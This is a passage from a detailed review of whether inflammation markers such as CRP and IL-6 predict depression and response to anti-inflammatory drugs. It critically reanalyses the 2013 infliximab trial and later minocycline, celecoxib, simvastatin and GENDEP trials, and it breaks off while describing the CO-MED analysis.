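Mendelian randomization is a way of estimating cause from genetic differences. Some people inherit a variant of a gene that gives them slightly more of a protein throughout life. Chance decides which of a parent's variants a child receives, much as it decides who gets the drug in a trial, and depression can't alter a person's genes. If the protein causes depression, people with the variant should be depressed more often. Researchers then scale the result:

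effect of the protein on depression = (effect of the variant on depression) ÷ (effect of the variant on the protein)

In a hypothetical example, a genetic variant raises CRP by 0.2 mg/L and a depression score by 0.1 points, so the estimated effect of CRP is 0.5 points per mg/L.

*The causal role of C-reactive protein and interleukin-6 on anxiety and depression* (Bekkevold, Damås and colleagues, 2023) sets out the three assumptions behind Mendelian randomization. The genetic variant must affect the protein, must affect depression only through that protein, and must not share a cause with depression. The second is the hardest to defend, because one gene often has several effects.

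Milaneschi and colleagues applied the method to the UK Biobank. Variants that increase IL-6 signaling raised the risk of fatigue and sleep problems, and each estimated effect was about three times its standard error. Variants that increase CRP did not raise the risk of any depressive symptom and seemed to lower the risk of suicidal thoughts and cognitive problems. *Role of inflammation in depression and anxiety*, which also uses the UK Biobank, reports the same contrast between IL-6 and CRP for depressive symptoms overall.

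This makes biological sense, because IL-6 largely drives CRP production. If IL-6 or obesity raises CRP and also lowers mood, CRP will be higher in depressed people even if it doesn't contribute to their depression. CRP could still be a useful marker, but the drug target would be IL-6. Investigators have since tried tocilizumab, an antibody that blocks the IL-6 receptor, in depressed patients with raised CRP.

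The genetic evidence for IL-6 is less solid than this contrast suggests. Both analyses rely on UK Biobank volunteers, who were only 5.5% of the people invited. If inflammation and depression both influence who volunteers, they can appear related in the sample when they aren't in the population. Bekkevold and colleagues used a Norwegian study with 68,769 participants and a participation rate of 54–69%. A genetically predicted doubling of CRP was associated with depression scores 2.4% higher (confidence interval −0.1% to 5.0%). Variants for higher IL-6 were associated with slightly lower scores, but the estimate was very imprecise. Its direction is also hard to interpret, because some variants in the IL-6 receptor gene raise the amount of IL-6 in the blood while weakening its signal. Neither the UK nor the Norwegian data provide good evidence that CRP itself is a major cause of depression,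 and the case for IL-6 needs replication outside the UK Biobank.

### From cytokines to motivation

How could a protein in the blood make someone lose interest in life? Li and colleagues describe most of the proposed route:

1. Infection, stress or excess fat raises cytokines in the body. Signals reach the brain and activate microglia, its resident immune cells, which release more cytokines.
2. The cytokines switch on two enzymes, IDO and TDO, which break down the amino acid tryptophan into kynurenine. The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, so less is available for that.
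3. Kynurenine crosses from the blood into the brain, where microglia convert it into quinolinic acid.
4. Quinolinic acid overstimulates NMDA receptors, which normally respond to the transmitter glutamate. Astrocytes, which support neurons, also clear away less glutamate. Too much stimulation can damage neurons and the connections between them.
5. Inflammation is also thought to reduce dopamine signaling in the striatum, a region that helps a person judge whether a reward is worth the effort. The person then becomes less willing to work for rewards.

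Reduced serotonin production might explain why patients with inflammation respond poorly to common antidepressants. These drugs make serotonin last longer between neurons, which would help less if the brain were making less of it. Inflammation may also sustain itself, because cytokines can make receptors less sensitive to cortisol, which normally restrains the immune system.

Some of the best causal evidence comes from animals. Wittenberg, Stylianou and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of immunomodulatory drugs on depressive symptoms*, cite experiments in which mice without IL-6 were less prone to depression-like behavior after repeated defeat by other mice. Ordinary mice became more prone to this behavior after a transplant of immune cells from animals that had reacted badly to defeat.

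Human evidence for the later steps is less direct. Li and colleagues report that brain scans of depressed patients consistently show more of a protein that marks active microglia, but one study in Osimo and colleagues' review found no increase in mild to moderate depression. For the last step, Worrell and colleagues describe weaker responses in the striatum and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex during reward tasks in patients with CRP above 3 mg/L. This is consistent with reduced dopamine, but the scans measure blood flow, not dopamine. A recent trial of infliximab tested the idea further by measuring motivation.

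### Mood in trials for other diseases

Doctors prescribe drugs against cytokines for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and other inflammatory diseases, and some trials of these drugs also measured mood. Kappelmann and colleagues pooled seven placebo-controlled trials with 2,370 participants and found an effect size of 0.40 in favor of the drugs (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.59). Only one of the seven, the 2013 infliximab trial, had participants whose main illness was depression. Without it, the estimate rises to 0.46.

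These results are hard to interpret because the drugs also relieve physical illness. A woman whose joints stop hurting may sleep better, return to work and feel happier, even if cytokines never affected her mood directly. Kappelmann and colleagues checked whether mood improved more in the trials where physical symptoms improved more, and found no significant relationship. But they had only six trials, and the confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so a strong relationship remains possible. In two further trials, all patients received a standard antirheumatic drug and some also received the anti-TNF drug etanercept. The effect on mood was only 0.19. If physical relief explained much of the benefit, we would expect a smaller effect in these trials, because the control group was getting some relief too.

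Wittenberg and colleagues could examine this more closely because they had data on individual patients. They combined 18 trials by two drug companies, with 10,743 participants and nine diseases. Among the 1,921 people who had reported frequent low mood or loss of pleasure before treatment, the drugs had an effect of 0.29 on depressive symptoms. Adjusting for the change in each patient's physical disease reduced the effect to 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.35. In patients whose physical disease had not responded, the effect was 0.38.

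Wittenberg and colleagues caution that the trials did not randomize highly depressed patients as a separate group. The comparison is still randomized because the group was defined by patients' answers before treatment, although small groups can differ by chance. The analysis of non-responders has a more serious weakness because it selects patients by what happened after treatment began. A patient can also miss the official threshold for response and still have much less pain.

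The adjusted figure of 0.20 could be too high or too low. A count of swollen joints or a score for affected skin doesn't capture everything that makes an illness miserable, so the estimate probably still includes some improvement in mood that came from physical relief. But if a fall in cytokines heals the joints and separately lifts mood, the adjustment may remove part of the antidepressant effect. A small direct effect on mood is the most plausible reading, but these trials can't establish its size.

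The benefit also varied with the drug's target, from 0.80 for antibodies against IL-6 to 0.48 for an antibody against two related cytokines, IL-12 and IL-23, and 0.30 for antibodies against TNF. For a drug that inhibits COX-2, the target of many common painkillers, it was −0.12. The large figure for IL-6 is consistent with the genetic evidence from UK Biobank, but it comes from about 60 highly depressed patients in two trials and was no longer significant after adjustment for physical health. The participants also had other diseases, most of them inflammatory, and few would have entered a psychiatric trial. Their results can't show whether these drugs help physically healthy people with depression and a CRP of 4 mg/L, or whether such people would benefit more than patients with low CRP.

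### A subtype or a continuum?

In 2025, Jha, Leboyer, Pariante and Miller considered in *JAMA Psychiatry* whether the next edition of the DSM should make inflammation a specifier for major depression. A specifier is a label clinicians add to a diagnosis, such as "with melancholic features". Worrell and colleagues, who include three of these four researchers, cite the paper to support the idea that there is a distinct inflammatory subtype with its own symptoms.

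Several studies find a pattern of symptoms linked to inflammation. In Chamberlain and colleagues' data, higher CRP was associated with slowed movement, broken sleep, inability to work and memories of feeling unloved as a child. But these associations came from a search through 139 measures, and BMI was among the strongest correlates. In Bernier and colleagues' sleep laboratory, 38% of patients with a recent loss of pleasure had CRP above 3 mg/L, compared with 25% of the others. This association remained after adjustment for age, sex, medication, diabetes and severity, but the final model did not include BMI.

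The two main markers, CRP and IL-6, are associated with partly different symptoms, which weakens the case for a single subtype. In the Dutch sample, Milaneschi and colleagues found that both were higher in people who slept too much. But people with higher CRP tended to eat more, people with higher IL-6 tended to eat less, and only IL-6 was related to loss of pleasure.

CRP levels also give little sign of a natural dividing line. *Role of inflammation in depression and anxiety* reports that depression became steadily more common as CRP rose. Osimo and colleagues' odds ratios were nearly the same at cutoffs of 1 mg/L (1.47), 3 mg/L (1.46) and 10 mg/L (1.52). A distinct inflamed group should make the ratios differ between cutoffs. Among the controls, 44% had CRP above 1 mg/L and 16% had CRP above 3 mg/L. If a tenth of depressed patients belonged to an inflamed subtype, all with CRP above 3 mg/L,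 and the rest were just like the controls, the odds ratio would be 1.25 at 1 mg/L and 1.69 at 3 mg/L. The nearly equal ratios fit a small upward shift in CRP among depressed people in general better than they fit a separate group, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow either.

A threshold could be useful even on a continuum. Blood pressure varies smoothly across the population, and doctors still treat people above a threshold because treatment prevents strokes. The case for a CRP threshold likewise depends on whether depressed patients above it benefit more from a particular drug than patients below it.

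## The 2013 infliximab trial and its split by C-reactive protein

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Tumor Necrosis Factor Antagonist Infliximab* (2013), Raison, Rutherford and colleagues reported a trial of infliximab in depressed patients, some with high CRP and some with low. The trial ran at Emory University in Atlanta from December 2008 to March 2011. The researchers knew of no earlier trial of a cytokine blocker in depressed patients who were otherwise healthy.

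Infliximab is an antibody that binds TNF, and doctors already used it for Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. The investigators chose it over aspirin and minocycline, which also reduce inflammation, because those drugs have other effects that could explain why a patient improved.

### Sixty patients and three infusions

The investigators recruited 60 outpatients aged 25 to 60 through television, radio and newspaper advertisements. All were at least moderately depressed and had not responded adequately to treatment in the current episode, which had lasted more than 15 years on average. Nine had bipolar disorder. Thirty-seven were on a stable antidepressant regimen, and 23 had taken no antidepressant for at least four weeks. The trial excluded people with autoimmune disorders, so relief from sore joints or an inflamed bowel couldn't explain an improvement in mood.

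Thirty patients received infliximab and 30 received a matching salt-water placebo. Each had a two-hour infusion at the start and at weeks 2 and 6, the standard opening course for inflammatory bowel disease. The main outcome was the change in HAM-D score over 12 weeks.

Before randomizing, the investigators divided patients by sex and by whether their CRP was at least 2 mg/L, the middle of the American Heart Association's moderate band. This kept inflammation similar in the two arms but didn't guarantee balance at 5 mg/L, the value that later became important. Thirteen patients on infliximab were above that level, compared with nine on placebo.

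The trial had 80% power to detect a difference of 5 HAM-D points, assuming a standard deviation of 7. That is a large effect, since antidepressants typically beat placebo by about 3 points. By the formula given earlier, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 170 patients. If only the 37% of patients with CRP above 5 mg/L benefited, by 5 points each, the average benefit would be 1.8 points and the trial would need about 460 patients. A null average result was therefore likely even if infliximab worked well in inflamed patients.

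### A line that crosses zero

Depression scores fell in both arms, and infliximab did no better than placebo (p = 0.92 for the difference between the arms, and p = 0.39 for the difference in how their scores changed over time).

Raison and colleagues then added the logarithm of baseline CRP to the analysis, so that a rise from 1 to 2 mg/L counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10. How the gap between the arms changed over the 12 weeks depended on patients' baseline CRP (p = 0.01). This interaction between treatment, time and log CRP is the trial's main evidence that inflamed patients respond differently.

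Raison and colleagues next plotted the estimated advantage of infliximab at each level of CRP. The line crossed zero at 4.98 mg/L. Above that point patients improved more on infliximab, and below it they improved more on placebo. The researchers rounded the figure to 5 and compared the 22 patients above it with the 38 at or below it. At week 12, the effect size in the high-CRP group was 0.41 in favor of infliximab, or 3.1 HAM-D points, and in the low-CRP group it was 0.82 in favor of placebo.

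The estimated benefit of infliximab is zero at 5 mg/L, so a patient at 5.1 mg/L could expect almost nothing from the drug. The figure shouldn't be read as the level at which infliximab starts to be worth giving. Splitting patients at this crossing point also makes opposite effects on the two sides very likely, whatever the cause of the slope. Raison and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on patients above 5 mg/L maximized the drug's apparent efficacy.

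The trial also provides very little information about patients near the 5 mg/L cutoff. Twenty-seven patients had CRP above 3 mg/L and 22 had CRP above 5 mg/L, so only five were in between. Mean CRP was 6.3 mg/L in the infliximab arm and 5.4 mg/L in the placebo arm. If the 38 low patients averaged about 2 mg/L, the 22 high patients averaged about 12 or 13, which is above the usual cutoff for a suspected infection. Patients across the trial were also heavy, with a mean BMI of about 32. The high group's results are therefore a poor guide to treating a depressed person with a CRP of 4 mg/L.

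### Counting responders

Raison and colleagues also counted responders, meaning patients whose HAM-D score fell by at least half at any point in the trial.

| Baseline CRP | Infliximab | Placebo | Difference in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 mg/L | 8 of 13 (62%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | +28 | 0.19 |
| 5 mg/L or below | 7 of 17 (41%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | −16 | 0.33 |
| All patients | 15 of 30 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 | 0.99 |

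The two differences cancel exactly. A real trial would show this pattern in the cancellation case described earlier, but chance could also produce it. Neither difference is significant by itself.

The interaction test below is a new calculation from the published counts, not a result that Raison and colleagues reported:

interaction = (8/13 − 3/9) − (7/17 − 12/21) = 0.282 − (−0.160) = 0.442

The variance of each response rate p in a group of n patients is p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up:

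standard error = √(0.0182 + 0.0247 + 0.0142 + 0.0117) = 0.262

The interaction is therefore about 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 26, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 96 points. Comparing odds ratios instead of percentages gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The p-value would have been about 0.22 instead of 0.09 if one more high-CRP patient on placebo had responded, and about 0.03 if one fewer had. Even 0.09 is too low, because the calculation treats the cut-off of 5 mg/L as fixed in advance, when it was derived from the same data.

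This weaker result doesn't contradict the published p-value of 0.01, because sorting patients into responders and non-responders, and into high and low CRP, discards information that the original analysis used. But Raison and colleagues also had some flexibility in that analysis. They included a squared term for log CRP because outcomes in each arm followed an upside-down U as CRP rose, a pattern they could only have seen in the data.

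From the same counts, they calculated that doctors would have to treat 3.45 patients above 5 mg/L with infliximab to get one extra responder, compared with 8 to 10 for conventional antidepressants. This comparison greatly overstates the evidence for infliximab, because the confidence interval around the 28-point difference runs from −12 to 69 points. The data are therefore compatible with infliximab producing fewer responders than placebo even in this group.

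The definition of response may also favor infliximab, because a patient counts as a responder even after a relapse. *Glucose and lipid-related biomarkers and the antidepressant response to infliximab* (Bekhbat, Chu and colleagues, 2018) gives week-12 scores for 52 of the 60 patients. Infliximab responders' scores had fallen 48% by then, from 24.6 to 12.8 points, so some had probably relapsed. Placebo responders' scores had fallen from 23.9 to 7.7. Remission, which Raison and colleagues measured only at week 12, was also more common on placebo, at 26% against 9%, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

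### How the result became "significant"

Raison and colleagues found no significant effect of treatment in either subgroup. The significant result was the interaction across all 60 patients. Many accounts nevertheless describe the benefit above 5 mg/L as statistically significant, including Spielmans's summary for psychiatrists, *Anti-Inflammatory Drug an Antidepressant?*, and an NEJM summary for clinicians. Psychiatric News called the differences in both subgroups significant.

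The error may come partly from the effect sizes. By the usual formula, an effect of 0.82 between groups of 17 and 21 patients is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which would normally be significant. But the 0.82 describes only week 12, and the significance tests covered the whole course of treatment, which may explain the discrepancy. The effect of 0.41 in the high-CRP group is less than one standard error from zero. On these figures, the evidence that infliximab did worse than placebo at low CRP is stronger than the evidence that it helped at high CRP.

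Yet summaries leave out the low-CRP result more often than any other. Emory University's *Targeting inflammation to treat depression* (2012), the press release for the trial, announced a "much better response" to infliximab in patients with high inflammation but didn't mention that the other patients had done better on placebo. In the release, Raison called the study "the first successful application of a biologic therapy to depression". Li and colleagues (2026) report only that patients with lower CRP did not appear to benefit.

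The review *Bipolar Disorder and Immune Dysfunction* describes a significant antidepressant effect in patients with raised CRP and TNF, but Raison and colleagues found no significant interaction between treatment and TNF or either of its two soluble receptors. All three were higher in infliximab responders than in non-responders, and there was no such difference among patients on placebo. But this compares the results of two separate tests and does not test the interaction itself.

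The lack of a TNF interaction is a difficulty for the theory, because infliximab blocks TNF. If blocking TNF relieves depression in patients who have too much of it, TNF levels should predict the benefit at least as well as CRP, a less direct marker. With 60 patients, though, the trial could easily have missed a real interaction.

### What the investigators expected

The trial's senior investigator, Andrew Miller, recalled in *Psychiatric News* that he was disappointed at first that infliximab hadn't helped everyone. He said the team then realized that an anti-inflammatory drug should probably work only in patients with high inflammation. Taken alone, this sounds like an explanation invented after a failed trial.

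Earlier documents better support the idea that the team expected inflammation to affect patients' response. Raison's grant abstract, *Neurobiological and Behavioral Effects of Cytokine Antagonism in Major Depression*, proposed giving a single infusion to 60 patients with raised inflammation. The team later enrolled patients at every level of CRP and gave three infusions, but it still stratified by CRP, and its statistical analysis plan listed baseline inflammation as a possible moderator of the treatment effect. A copy of the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Infliximab for Treatment Resistant Major Depression*, also suggests that patients with more inflammation may benefit most. Investigators can edit registry entries later, so the grant is better evidence of what the team expected.

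The change of plan was fortunate, because an enriched trial couldn't have revealed the apparent harm at low CRP.

The team predicted that inflamed patients would benefit more from infliximab, which makes the interaction between treatment and CRP more credible than one found in an open-ended search through dozens of patient characteristics. But the team did not predict the 5 mg/L cut-off, the shape of the relationship or the better results on placebo at low CRP, so the prediction lends no support to the cut-off.

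Raison and colleagues warn that the trial's low power may have made false positives more likely, including the CRP interaction. With low power, fewer true interactions reach significance, but the false-positive rate when there is no true interaction stays at 5%. False positives therefore make up a larger share of the significant results.

The trial had 22 high-CRP and 38 low-CRP patients, so the standard error of the interaction is about 0.54 standard deviations. If the true interaction were 0.5, the trial would have about a 15% chance of detecting it. In 200 trials like this one, half with a true interaction of that size and half with none, about 15 of the first hundred and five of the second would reach significance, so a quarter of the significant results would be false positives. With 80% power, only about 6% would be. A p-value of 0.01 is better evidence than one just below 0.05, but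 a significant interaction in a trial this small still warrants caution.

The observed interaction is 0.41 + 0.82 = 1.23 standard deviations, larger than most treatment effects in medicine. Like other significant results from small trials, it is probably exaggerated, even if inflamed patients do respond differently. *New Agents in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes a later trial in bipolar patients with signs of inflammation that found no advantage for infliximab at week 12.

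### Did infliximab harm patients with low CRP?

"Harm" here means patients improved less than they would have on placebo, not that they got worse. In the low-CRP group, 41% of patients on infliximab still responded, and the trial recorded no serious adverse events in either arm.

Raison and colleagues did not expect this result and offer two explanations. The first is that recovery from depression may require a small amount of inflammatory activity. Low levels of cytokines help neurons form and change their connections, and experiments in mice suggest that common antidepressants work partly through TNF. Blocking TNF in someone with little inflammation to begin with might therefore interfere with recovery.

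If infliximab harmed patients by blocking the action of antidepressants, the harm should have occurred mainly in patients who were taking them. The investigators checked whether psychiatric medication changed the effect of infliximab over time and found no significant difference. This result does not support the explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it because the trial was so small.

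The second explanation is that the dose was too high. The investigators used a dose meant for inflammatory bowel disease, which involves far more inflammation than depression does. A smaller dose might have avoided the harm, but the trial didn't compare doses.

A third possibility is that the arms differed by chance. In the low group, patients on placebo were more likely to be taking psychiatric medication (p = 0.03), which might have helped them improve, and to have another medical illness (p = 0.02). Adjusting for both differences did not substantially change the results, although adjustment is unreliable with 38 patients.

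The results for individual symptoms don't fit a simple account of harm either. Among patients with CRP above 5 mg/L, those on infliximab improved more than those on placebo in depressed mood, slowed movement, work and activities, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Some of these are the symptoms researchers most often link to inflammation. At low CRP, patients on infliximab also improved in slowed movement, anxiety and loss of pleasure, while those on placebo improved in guilt, worry about their health and general physical complaints. If infliximab worked only by reducing excess inflammation, it's hard to see why it would help with some of the same symptoms in patients who had little inflammation. However, these are median changes in single scale items, in groups of 9 to 21 patients.

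### The placebo arm

Half of the patients on placebo responded, which is a very high rate for people who had been depressed for 15 years. Raison told *Psychiatric News* that halfway through the trial the team was seeing "miracle cures", and that more than half of these patients had received salt water. The investigators suggest that people who volunteer for three infusions of an experimental drug are unusually motivated. Some patients were also receiving no other treatment, so the attention of a research team may have meant more to them.

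The placebo arm contributes at least as much to the CRP interaction as the infliximab arm. From the low-CRP group to the high-CRP group, the response rate rose by 20 percentage points on infliximab and fell by 24 points on placebo. Placebo non-responders had a mean CRP of 7.8 mg/L and placebo responders 3.1 mg/L, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Infliximab responders and non-responders had similar levels, 6.9 and 5.8 mg/L (p = 0.76). Emory University nevertheless announced that the chance of responding to infliximab rises with CRP.

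Raison and colleagues speculate that inflammation weakens the placebo response by making people withdraw socially. Cytokines cause social withdrawal in experiments, and a patient's relationship with the clinician may be an important part of why placebos work. A simpler possibility is that inflamed patients have a more persistent illness and improve less on anything that doesn't treat the inflammation.

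CRP would still be a predictive marker if it affected only the placebo response. But the interaction between CRP and treatment would then depend on how strongly patients respond to placebo, which varies greatly between trials. The interaction might be much smaller in a trial with a weak placebo response at every level of CRP.

Infliximab reduced inflammation. CRP was lower in the infliximab arm than in the placebo arm at every visit after the first infusion. Among responders, CRP fell by 4.7 mg/L on infliximab and rose by 1.3 mg/L on placebo. This doesn't show that the fall in CRP caused the improvement in mood, since infliximab would lower CRP whether or not it affected mood. Comparing responders with non-responders within the infliximab arm is more informative. CRP at week 12 was lower in the responders, but the difference wasn't significant.

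### Looking for a better marker than CRP

The team also looked for other ways to identify patients who respond to infliximab. In *Transcriptional signatures related to glucose and lipid metabolism predict treatment response*, Mehta, Raison and colleagues measured gene activity in white blood cells from 13 responders and 14 non-responders. They took blood before treatment and 6 hours, 24 hours and two weeks after the first infusion.

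Before treatment, 148 gene transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of active genes, differed between the two groups. Many were involved in making glucose or transporting cholesterol. In responders, about 48% of the 148 transcripts changed significantly over time. Responders also had less activity in genes through which TNF triggers cell death within a day of the infusion, and in genes of the innate immune system, the body's first line of defense, after two weeks. This suggests that infliximab measurably affected the immune cells of the patients who improved.

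It's much less clear that these genes identify people whom infliximab helps. The overall response rate was the same on infliximab and placebo, so many of the 13 responders would probably have improved without the drug. Mehta and colleagues found that the 148 transcripts were distinct from those associated with response to placebo, which partly addresses this problem. They also selected the transcripts from a very large number of candidates using data from 27 people, and transcripts chosen this way usually predict less well in new patients.

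In a follow-up, Bekhbat and colleagues measured glucose, cholesterol and other substances in stored blood from 52 of the trial's patients. Total cholesterol and LDL ("bad") cholesterol were higher in infliximab responders than in non-responders, with p-values just below 0.05. Neither differed significantly between placebo responders and non-responders. Glucose and the hormones that regulate it did not predict response, even though genes related to glucose had been prominent in the earlier study. Because the blood came from the same trial, the cholesterol result isn't an independent replication of the genetic one.

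One of the trial's findings does support a biological difference between patients with high and low CRP. Two weeks after the first infusion, cholesterol was lower on infliximab than on placebo only in patients who had started with CRP above 5 mg/L, and this interaction was barely significant (p = 0.044). Infliximab may therefore have had more effect on metabolism in inflamed patients than in others, but this doesn't establish that it had more effect on their depression.

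## Other trials that enrolled patients at all levels of inflammation

If depressed patients with raised CRP need anti-inflammatory treatment, other anti-inflammatory drugs should, like infliximab, help these patients more than patients with low CRP. Investigators have looked for this pattern in placebo-controlled trials of minocycline, celecoxib and simvastatin. Two more trials, GENDEP and CO-MED, compared standard antidepressant treatments with each other, and a Swedish trial gave omega-3 fatty acids to every patient.

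| Treatments | Patients analyzed | CRP cut-off | Status of the CRP analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minocycline or placebo, added to an antidepressant | 168 | Median, about 1 mg/L | Exploratory |
| Celecoxib or placebo, added to vortioxetine | 119 | 3 mg/L | Planned, with separate randomization above and below the cut-off |
| Simvastatin or placebo, added to escitalopram | 160 | 3 mg/L | Planned, as one of several subgroup analyses |
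| Escitalopram or nortriptyline (GENDEP) | 241 | 1 mg/L | Hypothesis stated first, in a trial designed for another purpose |
| Escitalopram alone or with bupropion (CO-MED) | 106 | 1 mg/L | Secondary, with the cut-off fixed in advance |
| Omega-3 for everyone | 97 | 1 mg/L | Planned |

### Minocycline and a low cut-off

Minocycline is an antibiotic that enters the brain and makes microglia less active. A few small trials had suggested that it relieves depression. *Effect of Minocycline on Depressive Symptoms in Patients With Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Hellmann-Regen, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine German university hospitals in 168 patients who had not responded adequately to an antidepressant. They stayed on it and took either 200 mg of minocycline a day or a placebo for six weeks.

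MADRS scores fell by about 8 points in both arms. The adjusted difference was 1.46 points in favor of minocycline (95% confidence interval −1.04 to 3.96). The response rate was 24% on placebo and 17% on minocycline. Neither difference was significant.

Hellmann-Regen and colleagues also divided the patients at the median CRP and found no sign that minocycline worked better in the upper half. They concluded that it doesn't outperform placebo even in patients with elevated CRP. The data don't support so broad a conclusion, because few of these patients had elevated CRP. The median was about 1.2 mg/L in the minocycline arm and 0.6 mg/L in the placebo arm, so the "high" half began near 1 mg/L, which is unremarkable in a healthy person. (The paper's running text gives medians ten times as high, but its table shows that this is a misplaced decimal point.)

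If log CRP followed a bell curve, its published averages imply that roughly 30 of the 168 patients were above 3 mg/L, the usual threshold for inflammation. If minocycline helped those 30 by 0.5 standard deviations and did nothing for anyone else, the half of patients with higher CRP would gain 0.18 on average and the other half nothing. The standard error of the interaction is about 0.31, so the trial had roughly a 9% chance of detecting this difference. The average benefit over all patients would be 0.09, and a trial would need about 3,900 patients to detect it.

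The investigators did not select patients by CRP because they suspected that people with treatment-resistant depression may have overactive microglia even when their blood tests look normal. If most such patients did have overactive microglia, and this kept them depressed, minocycline should have helped on average whatever their CRP. The trial gives no good evidence that it did. Six weeks may have been too short, since in an earlier trial of 41 patients minocycline's advantage became clear only at about week 8. But patients on placebo in that earlier trial hardly improved, which is very unusual and would make almost any drug look good.

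### Celecoxib and simvastatin

The Australian trial PREDDICT added celecoxib, a painkiller that inhibits the enzyme COX-2, to the antidepressant vortioxetine. The trial's protocol, *Anti-inflammatory treatment of depression*, describes it as the first adequately powered trial to test such a combination by baseline CRP. According to *Clinical Switching Strategies of Various Antidepressants to Vortioxetine in the PREDDICT Trial*, the hospital pharmacy drew up one randomization list for patients with CRP up to 3 mg/L and another for those above. This is the marker-stratified design described earlier, and it is the best design in the table for finding out whether CRP predicts benefit from an anti-inflammatory drug.

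Bernhard Baune and colleagues published the main result in 2021. The review *C-Reactive Protein as a Biomarker for Major Depressive Disorder?* reports that six weeks of celecoxib did no better than placebo among 119 participants. *Inflammation-stratified augmentation of vortioxetine with celecoxib* (Kavakbasi, Sampson and colleagues, 2024) then examined whether CRP predicted the outcome. In a 2025 letter on the plans of the research group ASPIRE, Worrell and colleagues report that a CRP above 3 mg/L did not predict response to celecoxib.

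Even with this design, a result from 119 patients is quite uncertain. If half of them were above 3 mg/L, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.37, and the trial would have had a 28% chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.5. A less even split would have lowered that chance further.

The two arms also took different doses of the antidepressant. *Emotional Blunting in Depression in the PREDDICT Clinical Trial* reports that patients on celecoxib took half the usual dose of vortioxetine, because celecoxib inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks down vortioxetine. If the halved dose was too low, it could have hidden a benefit of celecoxib. It's a less convincing explanation for the missing interaction, because a shortfall that affected high-CRP and low-CRP patients equally would lower the apparent benefit by the same amount in both groups and leave the difference between them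 unchanged.

*Simvastatin as Add-On Treatment to Escitalopram in Patients With Major Depression* (Otte, Chae and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol and also reduces inflammation. For 12 weeks, 160 depressed patients with obesity received either simvastatin or a placebo, and all of them started escitalopram at the same time. CRP was above 3 mg/L in 102 of the 157 patients with a measurement (65%), more than four times as many patients as were above 5 mg/L in the infliximab trial.

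MADRS scores fell by 14.0 points on simvastatin and 13.5 on placebo, a difference of 0.47 (confidence interval −2.08 to 3.02). The planned subgroup analysis by inflammatory status also found no significant effect. But simvastatin did reduce inflammation. CRP fell by 1.0 mg/L on simvastatin and rose by 0.6 mg/L on placebo (p = 0.003).

Inflamed patients made up two thirds of the sample, so this trial would probably have shown some sign of a benefit confined to them. If they had gained 4 points (about 0.5 standard deviations) and the other patients nothing, the average benefit would have been 2.6 points. That is near the top of the confidence interval, so a benefit of this size is unlikely but not impossible. The interaction test was weaker, with about a 32% chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.5.

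Obesity complicates the result, because many of these patients may have had high CRP for reasons unrelated to their depression. But many depressed patients with inflammation are obese, so CRP has to work in patients like these if it is to guide treatment.

Earlier trials of both drugs had been more encouraging. *Anti-inflammatory medications for the treatment of mental disorders* lists five trials of celecoxib added to an antidepressant for major depression. Four favored celecoxib at some point, although in one of them the advantage had disappeared by week 8. For statins, three pilot trials had suggested an effect size of 0.73, and Otte and colleagues planned their trial around that figure. When they pooled the statin trials, including their own, most of the smaller trials, which had fewer than 70 participants and a higher risk of bias, had found a benefit, but the three largest had found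 none. Simvastatin may therefore have shown no interaction with CRP because it doesn't relieve depression in anyone.

### Choosing between standard antidepressants

The clearest interaction with CRP comes from drugs that doctors don't prescribe for inflammation. Investigators set up GENDEP to study how genes affect the response to two standard antidepressants: escitalopram, which acts on serotonin, and nortriptyline, an older drug that acts mainly on norepinephrine. They randomized 468 patients, who knew which drug they were taking. *An Inflammatory Biomarker Predicts Differential Outcome of Depression Treatment* (Uher, 2014) reported on the 241 patients with CRP measurements, 115 on escitalopram and 126 on nortriptyline.

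Patients with CRP below 1 mg/L improved by about 3 MADRS points more on escitalopram than on nortriptyline, while those with higher CRP improved by about 3 points more on nortriptyline. The interaction between CRP and drug was 3.27 points (confidence interval 1.65 to 4.89), about four standard errors from zero, so chance is a much less likely explanation here than in the infliximab trial. The 3.27 is a regression coefficient, so it needn't equal the 6-point gap between the two differences, 3 − (−3).

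This is another example of cancellation. If half of all patients have CRP above 1 mg/L, neither drug is better on average, but choosing each patient's drug by CRP would gain 1.5 points per patient over giving everyone the same drug. That is a worthwhile gain, about half the usual advantage of an antidepressant over placebo.

Several things support the result. The team predicted an interaction before testing for it. Patients with and without blood samples were alike in severity and outcome. Patients knew which drug they took, which might have led them to prefer one, but it's hard to see why that preference would reverse at 1 mg/L.

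GENDEP had no placebo group, so it can't show whether inflammation makes escitalopram work less well, makes nortriptyline work better, or both. A doctor can choose between the two drugs without knowing this, but it matters for explaining the interaction. Norepinephrine inhibits the release of TNF, so nortriptyline might work partly by reducing inflammation. Uher's team couldn't test this because they hadn't measured cytokines repeatedly, and nortriptyline also acts on histamine, acetylcholine and serotonin receptors.

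CRP may also have been a proxy for body weight. In another large antidepressant trial, iSPOT-D, escitalopram did better than venlafaxine in patients of normal weight, and venlafaxine did better in patients with a BMI of 35 or more. Venlafaxine, like nortriptyline, affects norepinephrine. If weight is what matters, a doctor could choose the drug by the patient's weight, without a blood test.

### Has anyone replicated GENDEP?

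The closest to a replication is a secondary analysis of the CO-MED (Combining Medications to Enhance Depression Outcomes) trial. It covered two of the trial's three arms, in which patients took escitalopram with either a placebo or bupropion, an antidepressant that acts on dopamine and norepinephrine. According to the trade publication G2 Intelligence, the researchers set the cut-off at 1 mg/L in advance. Thirty-seven of the 51 patients on escitalopram and placebo were at or above it, as were 37 of the 55 on escitalopram and bupropion.

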